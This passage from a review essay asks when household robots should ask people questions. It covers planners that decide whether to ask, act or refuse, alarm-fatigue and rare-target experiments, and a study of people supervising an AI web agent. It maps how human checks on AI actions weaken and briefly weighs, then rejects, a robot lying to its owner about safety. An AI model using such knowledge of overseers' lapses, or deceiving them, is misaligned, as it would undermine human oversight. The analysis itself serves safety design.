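which equals the number of correct steps divided by the number of steps plus questions. A question therefore costs as much as an extra step. Suppose that a robot gets 9 of 12 steps right without asking, a utility of 0.75. If it asks six questions and gets all 12 right, its utility falls to 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. It could afford only four questions to correct those three errors.

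The researchers ran this test over several simulated days, with 12 hourly steps a day, ten simulated people and five household scenes. A model prompted with a couple of examples reached high accuracy, mainly by asking many questions. Two trained planners reached strong accuracy with fewer questions, and they often asked a lot at first and less as they built up a history with the person. One of them was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it most for acting correctly without asking and less for asking a necessary question, and penalized it slightly for a needless question and heavily for a wrong action.

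This measure suits questions about which mug to fetch better than questions about danger, because it counts fetching the wrong mug and scalding a child as equal errors. A question with a 1 in 556 chance of preventing an error would always lower the score, however serious the error. The researchers acknowledge that their measure penalizes every question equally, but its equal weighting of errors matters more for safety.

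*Ask When It Pays* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) penalizes some types of question more than others. A simulated robot has to find a particular object, such as one laptop among several, and can ask about the object's appearance, its room, the route to it, or whether the object in view is the right one. A route question carries the largest penalty (0.240) and a confirmation the smallest (0.103). If the robot succeeds, its score is e raised to minus the total penalty, so asking one route question lowers the score for a success from 1 to about 0.79.

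The researchers ran four existing navigation agents on 500 searches, first with no penalty for asking questions and then with penalties. One agent, GTA, cut its questions from 8.25 per search to 3.44, while its success rate fell only from 26.7% to 26.0%, so more than half of its questions had made almost no difference to its success. Two other agents also kept roughly the same success rate with far fewer questions, but the fourth, COIN, fell from 18.6% to 13.0% when it asked fewer.

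The penalty for each type of question reflects how much the answer helps the robot, not how much the question bothers the person. Zhao and colleagues estimated that help from written navigation instructions and dialogues. Confirmation questions carry the smallest penalty, but a robot that keeps asking "is this the one?" may be the most irritating to live with.

Value-of-information methods apply a more basic test, which is whether the answer could improve what the robot does next. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a planner in which a language model lists several things the person might want and weights them by plausibility. It then simulates the person's answers to a possible question and estimates how well the robot's best action would turn out after each answer. The robot asks only if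 the average result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than acting at once. By this test, the soup robot's question about its two microwave-safe bowls has no value.

In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also scored about six percentage points higher than a planner that always asked.

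The method also asks less when the person can easily correct a mistake afterwards, which makes sense for milk but not for a falling pitcher. It can value a question about a hazard only if the language model's guesses include that hazard. If none of them includes a cable running through a handle, asking about the lamp appears worthless.

Telling a language model the penalty for asking a question doesn't seem to be a reliable way to prevent needless questions. Pathak and Krishna set a penalty of 1 for a correct repair, added 10 for a wrong one, and varied the penalty for a question from 1 to 10. When that penalty is 3, a robot that diagnoses 40% of failures correctly should ask, since the average total penalty is 7.0 for acting without asking and 5.4 for asking. When it is 10, asking is never worthwhile. Three of the six models they tested asked every time at every penalty level, and none of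 the others adjusted properly. Some of the questions were also avoidable. When an object slipped from the gripper, a small classifier could identify the cause from the robot's force sensors 99% of the time, compared with at most 55% from camera images. Four of the six models diagnosed these failures better when they received the force readings as text.

### When asking is worse than refusing

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) calculates when a robot should execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless question, 4 to refusing a clear instruction and 20 to executing an unsafe one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2, because the person may insist and the robot may then carry it out. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability of danger is below about 5%, refuses when it is above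 60% and asks in between.

The cost of 2 assumes that the robot goes on to execute only 1 in 20 of the unsafe instructions it asks about. This is the faithful-helper assumption again, but here it is a number that a designer can change. If a question stops an unsafe action with probability s, asking about one costs

1 + 20 × (1 − s).

With s at 95%, this gives Derner's figure of 2. With s at 50%, asking has the lowest penalty only when the probability of danger is between 10% and 21%, a narrower range. At 30%, asking is never the best choice, so the robot should always either act or refuse. If the person approves everything and the robot obeys, asking about an unsafe action carries a penalty of 21, more than doing it without asking.

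These thresholds depend on Derner's costs, which reflect preferences rather than measurements. Still, the calculation suggests that a robot should refuse more often once its owner has stopped reading its questions, even though refusals are annoying too. A designer who keeps the original thresholds would be relying on a check that the owner no longer makes.

In tests with three small language models from 2026, CATWAY executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57–0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs and an agent without safeguards. The tests used written instructions, so no robot moved, and the danger was in the request itself. A household robot also has to notice dangers in its own plans for carrying out a harmless request.

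### Who answers the questions

Nearly all of these tests replace the person with a program, a script or an assumption.

| Work | Who answers |
|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | A person assumed to be always right, with simulated preferences in the sorting test |
| Liang and colleagues | Nobody; the researchers compare the robot's options with labelled answers |
| *PACT* | A simulated person who reveals the true intention or task |
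| Zhao and colleagues | A program with access to the target's location and appearance |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | A language model playing a user with hidden preferences |
| Pathak and Krishna | A script with fixed rates of right, vague and wrong answers |
| Derner | A script that clears up ambiguous instructions and confirms all others |

Some of the simulations are quite realistic in other ways. The simulated people in *PACT* have personalities and daily routines, and earlier validation found that their intentions resembled those of real people. But that validation covered daily activities, not patience with a robot's questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tried an "inattentive" simulated user in a separate question-answering test, and they call testing with real users an important next step. A user who is inattentive from the start is easier to plan for than one who becomes inattentive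 because of the robot's questions.

One exception is *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), which added a physical user study to its simulations. It found that supervisory workload was lower with its method, though the participants were few and mostly novices.

Planner tests can therefore show whether a question was necessary, given what the robot knew and what the person wanted, but not how 50 needless questions affect the answer to the next one, because the stand-ins for people don't tire of answering. Including that effect could change which planner looks best. In a simulated month, KnowNo and introspective planning would differ even more if each needless question made the person slightly less careful with the next. Researchers could add such a person to their simulations quite easily, but they would first need experiments on people to measure how fast care declines.

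## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and ignored warnings

Experiments with alarms come closest to measuring how quickly people become less careful, because researchers can control how often an alarm is true and count the responses. In the cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, people who have heard many false alarms tend to respond less, or more slowly, to the next one. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this effect in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, starting with a simple threat and adding complications in later experiments. Breznitz looked for the average effect first and left differences between people for later, but those differences turned out to matter because an average can hide opposite responses.

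### Responding as often as the alarm is right

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, a dissertation by Bliss (1993), 138 students worked on computer tasks while alarms went off at three levels of urgency. Either 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded at a rate roughly equal to the share of alarms that were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none. Alarm urgency and task difficulty changed the response rates only modestly. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, the journal version by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), made the result well known.

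Matching is a poor policy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a share q of alarms are true and a person responds to a share q of them at random, the person is right with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

When a quarter of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random quarter of them is right 62.5% of the time and misses three-quarters of the dangers. A person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time but misses every danger. In the earlier invented example, 1 in 556 of the robot's questions concerned a real hazard. A person who looked into questions at random at that rate would check one every eight weeks and catch a real hazard about once in 85 years. But this extrapolates far below the 25% rate of true alarms that Bliss tested.

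Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, covered a wider range in four experiments with 256 students. Each student ran a simulated chemical plant, doing arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system inspected about six containers a minute. A red light meant a container might be faulty, and the student had five seconds to send it back. The system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were true. After a practice round, they told the students the real figures.

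In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all when 70% or 90% were true. The effect was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.54. (Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor accounts for, once the variation due to other factors is set aside.)

Many of the students were not matching, although these averages suggest they were. Of the 35 students for whom at most half of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, another 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all. Ignoring every alarm let all the faulty containers through, but it left more time for arithmetic and was sensible under the payment scheme, which gave two points for a right decision and took away two for a wrong one.

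People may slow down before they stop responding. In an experiment reported in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995), most responses were quick when at least 39% of warnings were true, but slow when only 25% were.

### When people can check the alarm

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students look at the data behind an alarm before deciding. Students had to pause their arithmetic for about eight seconds to make a check. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody ignored 90% of the alarms, even when nine out of ten were false, and checking was the most common response in every group except the one with the most reliable alarms. Students in the group where only 10% of alarms were true made the right decision on 98% of them.

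The students checked more than the payment scheme justified. At the lowest reliability, checking all of the roughly 42 alarms in a 13-minute block gained at most about 17 points over ignoring them. Students who could check completed about 14 fewer arithmetic orders per block than similar groups in the first experiment, and so lost about 21 points. This is a rough comparison between different people, but it counts against the idea that people stop checking as soon as it loses them more than it gains. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students minded missing a fault more than raising a false alarm, though both carried the same penalty.

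Making the check harder had little effect. With 60 new students and a check that took 14 seconds, only three people ignored more than 80% of alarms. But in the fourth experiment, another 60 students also had a third task, and the group for whom only 10% of alarms were true again ignored most of them. Three of the 12 people in that group ignored more than 90%.

This suggests that a household robot should include something to look at with its question, such as a picture of the cable, and that the timing of the question matters a great deal. A person who would happily check the lamp at ten in the morning may not do so at six in the evening while cooking. It is less clear that people would keep checking if they had to walk across the room, since even the harder check in the laboratory required only a computer mouse.

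### What people make of silence

The alarm researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance, and missed dangers should reduce reliance.

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report that became a journal article in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested how false alarms and missed failures affected 32 students. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that the researchers had made hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials. Each trial lasted 30 seconds. One group had no help, and another had a voice alert that was always right. A third group's alert caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The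 fourth group's alert gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

False alarms damaged both compliance and reliance. Students whose alert gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alert and 0.91 seconds for those with no alert. They still agreed with 93% of true alerts, so most of the harm was delay, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also steered worse than the perfect-alert group while the alert was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. The steering difference was about 1.9 standard deviations, but this estimate is very imprecise because each group had eight people. Misses reduced reliance but did not slow the response to true alerts.

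Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to regard the whole system as unreliable. Manzey and colleagues did not find this effect, as their students trusted a green light however many red alarms had been false. But their experiments were not designed to look for it, and green lights became more reliable whenever alarms became less so.

A household is likely to assume that all is well when a robot is silent. In the starting example, only about 1 in 95,000 of the actions the robot takes without asking is hazardous, so relaxing is reasonable on average. Relaxing is much less reasonable for unlisted hazards, which the robot may not detect at all.

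Needless questions might make people watch a silent robot more closely, as the students watched their gauge, if people conclude that the robot doesn't know what it is doing. But a needless question is also evidence that the robot plans well, so people might instead trust it more and neither read its questions nor watch it work. Dixon's experiment can't show which would happen, because its alert only reported on the gauge and didn't plan any actions.

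### Graded alarms and feedback

A likelihood alarm has several levels, which show how probable a danger is. Wiczorek and Manzey proposed it in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* to keep people from ignoring alarms, which is unsafe, or checking every one, which wastes time. Their likelihood alarms improved decisions when people had no other information. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk later compared alarm types in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*. People made the fewest wrong decisions with four levels and the most with a yes-or-no alarm.

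Graded alarms do not always help. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did no better with a three-level traffic alert than with a two-level one. In two further experiments, graded alarms lost their advantage when checking became more demanding.

Suppose the robot from the starting example marks a question as urgent when its suspicion score passes the highest threshold in the earlier table, and as routine otherwise. It then asks one urgent question every five days, and 1 in 24 of these concerns a real hazard, which may be often enough to keep people's attention. Only about 1 in 1,040 routine questions concerns a real hazard, but the routine questions still include more than half of the hazards the robot asks about. If the robot's sensitivity (d′) to an unlisted hazard is 1, the share is higher still, and it would mark about 93% of its questions about that hazard as routine.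 A family that learned to read only the urgent questions would miss nearly all the questions about that hazard.

Telling people how their decisions turned out can also help. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, asked 80 students to sort good products from faulty ones by the length of bars on a screen, with advice from an automated aid. The half who were told after every decision whether they had been right followed the aid more (partial eta squared = 0.18). When the aid was more accurate than the students, feedback raised the joint sensitivity of student and aid from 2.0 to 2.5, close to the aid's own 2.6. With a poor aid, feedback made no difference, and the students did worse than they had alone.

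Half of the products in that experiment were faulty, so participants got useful feedback every few seconds. At home, accurate feedback would nearly always show that the action was harmless, which could teach people even faster that the questions aren't worth reading. If a person refuses to let the robot move the lamp, nobody finds out whether the pitcher would have fallen.

### Air traffic control, roads and weather

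The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear outside the laboratory. Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied radar records of 497 alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

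This is good evidence that skilled people can tolerate many false alarms. But the controllers were watching the radar anyway, so they didn't depend on the alert to find a conflict. Also, more than half of their alerts were true, so a conflict alert was about 300 times as likely to be right as a question from the invented robot.

The lack of a response to an alert is also hard to interpret. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most safety alerts, but many of those alerts were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en route airspace were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so they could have counted a true alert as a nuisance because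 a controller ignored it.

Results for weather warnings are also mixed. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a decision aid. Very high and very low false-alarm rates led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. The range was narrow, with false alarms making up between 53% and 68% of the aid's recommendations to salt. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast helped more, raising compliance by about 0.6 of a standard deviation at the economically best setting.

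A robot could also give a probability, but a low number may discourage people from taking precautions. In a related experiment with the same task, people who saw a frost probability of about 17–23% salted less often than people who saw only a temperature, even though salting was the better choice. Similarly, if a robot said "There is a 1 in 556 chance that this is dangerous", many people might take that as a reason to say yes.

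Outside the laboratory, most people who evacuate needlessly before a hurricane appear willing to evacuate again. But the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that warnings about hazards with many false alarms gradually become less effective at getting people to act in advance.

The studies may disagree partly because their participants experienced different numbers of false alarms. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed licensed drivers short dashcam videos and measured how quickly they spotted a hazard. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, so every warning beep was correct, and the beeps made 46 drivers faster. In the second, half of the videos were safe and some beeps were false. The beeps gave 48 drivers no measurable benefit, whether they were right 80% or 50% of the time. Song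 and Wolfe point out that several studies in which false alarms did little harm had exposed people to eight or fewer, while their drivers heard at least 20. The invented robot would ask 20 needless questions in two days.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. The drivers found about 93% of hazards anyway, so the beeps could not help much, and hazards also became less common between the two experiments. Differences in the task probably matter at least as much. A householder is more like the students in the busy chemical plant, who could check an alarm but had two other things to do, than like a controller, who can see the aircraft on a screen.

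### From half an hour to several months

The laboratory experiments give little evidence of how far response rates would fall in a home. Even at the lowest reliability in the chemical plant experiment, a true alarm came about every three minutes, whereas a question about a real hazard comes every 56 days in the starting example. The researchers also told the students the odds, which a family would have to guess.

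Half an hour is also too short to show much fatigue. When the students could check alarms, they ignored fewer in the second block than in the first, the opposite of what habituation would produce. When they couldn't check, they came to respond less to unreliable alarms and more to reliable ones, so they seem to have been settling on a policy. Someone who has answered a robot's questions every day for months may respond differently, and so may someone who has just come back from a week away.

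Higher stakes at home could also make people more likely to check a robot's questions. A student who missed a faulty container lost only two points, yet many still checked alarms that were nearly always false. A parent has far more reason to check a question about a hot pan. But the students were paid to sit at the screen, and the session ended before checking could become tedious.

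## Laboratory experiments on rare targets and trusted machines

A person can take a robot's questions seriously, intend to check each one, and still approve a bad action. The students in the chemical plant experiments got a true alarm every few minutes. When dangers are much rarer, or a machine has been right for a long time, people miss problems even when they are looking for them.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

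In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and watched a system for malfunctions. Automation also monitored that system, but it missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch. The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed either low or high throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

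After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than people using automation whose reliability changed. When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability changed. Complacency appeared only when the machine's reliability was constant and people had other work to do. Someone making dinner near a robot that has behaved the same way for months is in a similar situation.

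*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, traces complacency largely to attention. It links complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. Automation bias leads to omission errors, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they follow its wrong advice. Beginners, experts and teams all make these errors. According to the review, simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

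Omission errors can occur during the roughly 190 actions a day that the invented robot takes without asking. A question, by contrast, interrupts the person and should briefly bring back their attention. But "May I move the lamp?" also implies that moving the lamp is a good idea, so approving a dangerous plan is closer to a commission error. The flight simulation is therefore better evidence about people who watch a robot work than about people who answer its questions.

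The word "complacency" can also be unfair. Someone with three tasks can't watch everything, so they will miss some failures even if they divide their attention sensibly. A missed failure is a sign of complacency only if the person checked less often than the risk justified, and researchers need a standard of sensible checking to establish that. Still, sensible checking doesn't obviously explain the 1993 result, because some people in the constant-reliability condition had poor automation throughout, which gave them more reason to check than anyone else.

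### How often people miss rare targets

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with images somewhat like airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when 1 image in 100 did.

Targets in a home would be rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

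In the starting example, only 0.18% of the robot's questions concern a real hazard, so most particular kinds of hazard would count as ultra-rare. If people refused only 27% of the hazardous actions put to them, a robot that asked about 90% of hazards would prevent about 24% of hazards. That figure may be too pessimistic, because game players make quick decisions, while a householder can walk over and look. The players also had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, so rarity may not be the only reason they missed them.

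Training doesn't reliably protect people from the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, although an earlier study of radiologists found no significant effect. Wolfe estimated in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* that rarity might account for about half of the cancers missed in screening. Wolfe also said people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over the effect, so telling a family to take each question seriously may not help much.

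### Why people miss them

Psychologists disagree about the cause, and the answer matters for how a robot should ask.

One possibility is that the person raises their threshold for saying that something is there. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, describes the low-prevalence effect as largely, though not entirely, a change of this kind. When targets are rare, people miss more of them but usually also raise fewer false alarms. A householder with a higher threshold would notice that the cable runs close to the pitcher but decide that it is probably fine, and would also refuse fewer harmless actions. Some of this change is reasonable, since a rare danger should require stronger evidence.

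Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to widen a category as its members become scarce. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts this with the usual result and examines whether feedback determines which happens. A family that widened its idea of danger would start refusing to let the robot move lamps that were safe to move.

After many images without a target, people may also learn to stop looking too soon and miss whatever takes longest to find. At home, they would be much more likely to miss a cable behind a pitcher than a knife in plain view. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects this explanation for moving displays. Slowing people down hasn't solved the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026)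 lists several failed remedies, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. A robot that made people wait five seconds before answering "yes" might therefore delay their answers without making them look more carefully.

A third explanation is that people see the target but have already given their usual answer. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Each person judged 1,400 images. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

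| Images containing a tool | Tools missed, no correction key | Tools missed, with correction key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People with the key initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, then used it to correct nearly two-thirds of those misses. People without the key also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity makes no difference when people can correct themselves seems too strong, because the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% and a group of ten people is too small to rule out a real increase. Chen and Howe report that being able to correct an answer did not help in harder searches.

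A householder who makes this kind of error will say "yes" and then "no, wait". The robot could pause for two or three seconds after each approval and then begin with a slow, reversible movement. This would require no extra attention, so it seems worth doing even if few errors are of this kind. Such errors may well be less common at home than in an experiment where people answer every three seconds for over an hour.

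The newest explanation is that people miss rare targets because their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After one in four searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered. On displays with a target, minds wandered more often in the 10% group. Adding target frequency to statistical models that already included mind wandering often did little to improve the predictions.

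Dewis and colleagues nevertheless think rarity also has some direct effect, partly because so much earlier research would otherwise be hard to explain. The experiment didn't control when people's minds wandered, and people who suspected they had just missed something may have been more willing to say they weren't concentrating. To make this less likely, the researchers gave no feedback on answers.

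If mind wandering is the main cause, a householder's misses should cluster in certain periods, such as the hour around dinner, and should include obvious hazards. A slow answer wouldn't prove that the person was careful, because people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to say that a display contained no target. A designer who looks only for one-second approvals would overlook someone who hears the question, keeps thinking about work and says yes after six seconds.

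### Remedies that make targets more common

People who practice with a reliable machine mostly learn that it is reliable, so one idea is to let them see it fail. The closest evidence comes from the flight simulation, where people kept catching failures when the machine's reliability varied. But it varied throughout the session, so the result doesn't show that a few demonstrations on the day a robot arrives would still help months later. A robot also can't be made unreliable every ten minutes to keep its owner alert.

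Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only one helped people find more rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy was to insert bursts of frequent targets, with feedback. In the procedure Chen and Howe describe, people searched 1,000 images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. At intervals they also completed ten blocks of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and learned after each answer whether they were right. Their miss rate on the rare targets was then no higher than on the frequent ones.

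They also raised more false alarms, so they had become more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless items. Later studies of baggage screeners and of cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, found that bursts improved this ability too. A few more false alarms would matter less at home than at an airport. If a family refused an extra 5% of harmless requests, the invented robot would have to abandon or change one more harmless action every two days.

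The size of the bursts is a bigger problem. A household that copied the experiment would answer 40 staged questions for every 100 ordinary ones, or 40 every ten days. The effect also wears off within a few dozen trials, which would be several days of questions at home. An experiment that lasts an afternoon can't show whether the effect would last through several nights of sleep.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) describes an easier method, false feedback. Schwark and colleagues told people that some of their correct "nothing there" answers had been misses, and they then found more of the rare targets. A robot could do the same by falsely telling its owner that they had just approved something dangerous. But this would be a lie about the family's safety, and if someone found out, the family could stop trusting the robot's real warnings.

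### Planted questions

Airports test screeners throughout the working day with Threat Image Projection, a system that many countries require. It adds a false image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and if the screener reports it, the system reveals at once that it was a test. Becker and colleagues write that a screener whose monthly score falls too low must take further training. They also cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. Data on screeners' performance with the system are classified, so outsiders can't easily find out which settings work best.

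In their own first experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. Some students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the others, all containing a T and followed by feedback. Others saw extra displays in a single burst. Both methods helped people find a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no measurable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the hit rate for the target that appeared in most of the extra displays rose with or without feedback, from 70.5% to 78.9% overall. The other target seemed to benefit only when people received feedback.

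Planted targets can make people search longer even when they know about them. Chen and Howe told participants that many images would contain planted targets and explained why. Under one system, two people searched every image, as in Australian breast screening. Under the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on images with planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. People took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image was clear under the second system, compared with 13.5 seconds under the first. They probably found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. A second experiment with more realistic tumours found no convincing gain in sensitivity, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

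At the rate Becker and colleagues used, planted questions would add two tests to the invented robot's ten daily questions. Over 56 days, the family would answer 112 tests and one question about a real hazard, so anyone who noticed a danger in a question could be about 99% sure that it was a test. This needn't matter if they still say no, which is the right answer to both. But each time they approved a test by mistake, nothing would break and the robot would explain that it had only been checking, so the family could easily learn that approving something dangerous has no consequences.

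The tests also do little to change the behavior of someone who weighs effort against risk, because catching a planted question prevents no harm. They can help only if they change what people expect to see or if people dislike failing them.

Planted questions also suit people who answer from a screen, such as the remote operators of some home robots, much better than people in the same room. An airport can add a gun to an X-ray because the screener sees only the image. If a robot sent a doctored photograph in which the cable ran through the pitcher's handle, a careful person who went to look at the lamp would find nothing wrong and might conclude that the robot's camera was faulty. The robot could avoid this by arranging a real hazard, but no family should accept that.

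Even for remote operators, tests mainly help with the dangers they include. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, 160 people searched for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, people found more of the other Ts but no more of the Os, and the reverse was also true. Chen and Howe describe a similar result with luggage, where having to find a water bottle that appeared in 44% of images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also concludes that adding targets nobody really needs to find is a poor remedy. Tests can't include a hazard that nobody has listed, so tests about hot pans and knives may not help people notice the cable.

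Changing the question may help people search, but it doesn't determine what they decide. Becker and colleagues report that the low-prevalence effect disappeared when Taylor and colleagues asked people which item most resembled the target instead of whether a target was present. A robot could similarly ask, "What is most likely to go wrong if I lift this lamp?" But the effect returned when other researchers also asked people to decide whether the item they had chosen was a target. A householder might correctly name the cable as the likeliest problem and then say it will probably be all right.

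### Checking what an AI agent does

Most of these experiments used letters or luggage. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, instead tested people supervising an AI agent. They built 16 websites, each with a deceptive design, such as a ticked box that shares personal data or a false suggestion that the user must create an account. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. Participants supervised by watching recordings of the agent at work, and could approve by letting a recording play on or object by skipping it.

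People who supervised the agent avoided the deception more often in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for the ticked box but fell from 40% to 25% for unnecessary registration. Only about 11 people did each task each way, so the percentages for individual tasks are very rough. The agent's caution also explains some of the improvement, because the researchers had chosen the most cautious agent they tested and it sometimes stopped to ask for confirmation.

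The supervisors did not get better at noticing deception. They reported noticing nothing wrong in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone. They often avoided harm because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. Otherwise they mostly accepted its choices and looked only where it was working. One participant said of a product the agent had picked, "I did not even see other ones."

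These results are partly encouraging for household robots. Stopping whenever something looks odd could prevent harm from a hazard that nobody has identified, and people almost always examined the agent's action when it explicitly asked them to confirm. But each person supervised only eight tasks, all with a trap, whereas a robot's owner would have hundreds of uneventful tasks between hazards. People who watch only the robot's gripper might also miss the pitcher.

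### Failing to look and failing to recognise

A person who approves a hazardous action may not have looked properly, or may not have understood what they saw. In the best-known demonstration of the first problem, people count how often a team passes a ball while someone in a gorilla suit walks through the game. About half fail to report the gorilla (Wolfe, 2022), even though they know what a gorilla looks like, and they are surprised when they see it afterwards.

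To illustrate the second problem, suppose a robot asks whether it may clean the bathroom sink with descaler. Its owner remembers putting bleach in the sink ten minutes ago and thinks about the question, but says yes because they don't know that acidic descaler and bleach together release chlorine gas. A louder chime, a longer pause or a daily test about hot pans wouldn't have changed the answer.

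Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 people to distinguish two ways of missing a target. Planted targets reduced the share of targets that people missed without ever looking at them from 17.8% to 12.5%, but didn't measurably reduce the share that people looked at directly and still failed to report. The second kind of error isn't the same as ignorance, since everyone knew the letters T and O. But if practice with the right answer doesn't help people identify a familiar letter in front of them, it is unlikely to teach them about a danger they have never heard of.

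An unlisted hazard is also hard to look for because nobody can say in advance what it looks like. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people searched for specific objects and for anything that belonged to certain broad categories. When category targets were rarer than specific objects, people missed 37.5% of the category targets but only 5% of the specific objects. The difference disappeared only when category targets were four times as common. "Anything dangerous" is a very broad category, and dangerous things are very rare in a home.

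The refusal rate is the share of hazardous actions put to a person that the person refuses. It equals the rate at which people attend to a hazard multiplied by the rate at which they recognise it when they do, so it cannot exceed the recognition rate. If people recognise a familiar hazard 90% of the time when they attend to it, raising attention from 30% to 100% lifts the refusal rate from 27% to 90%. If they recognise an unfamiliar hazard only 20% of the time, the same increase in attention lifts the refusal rate from 6% to 20%.

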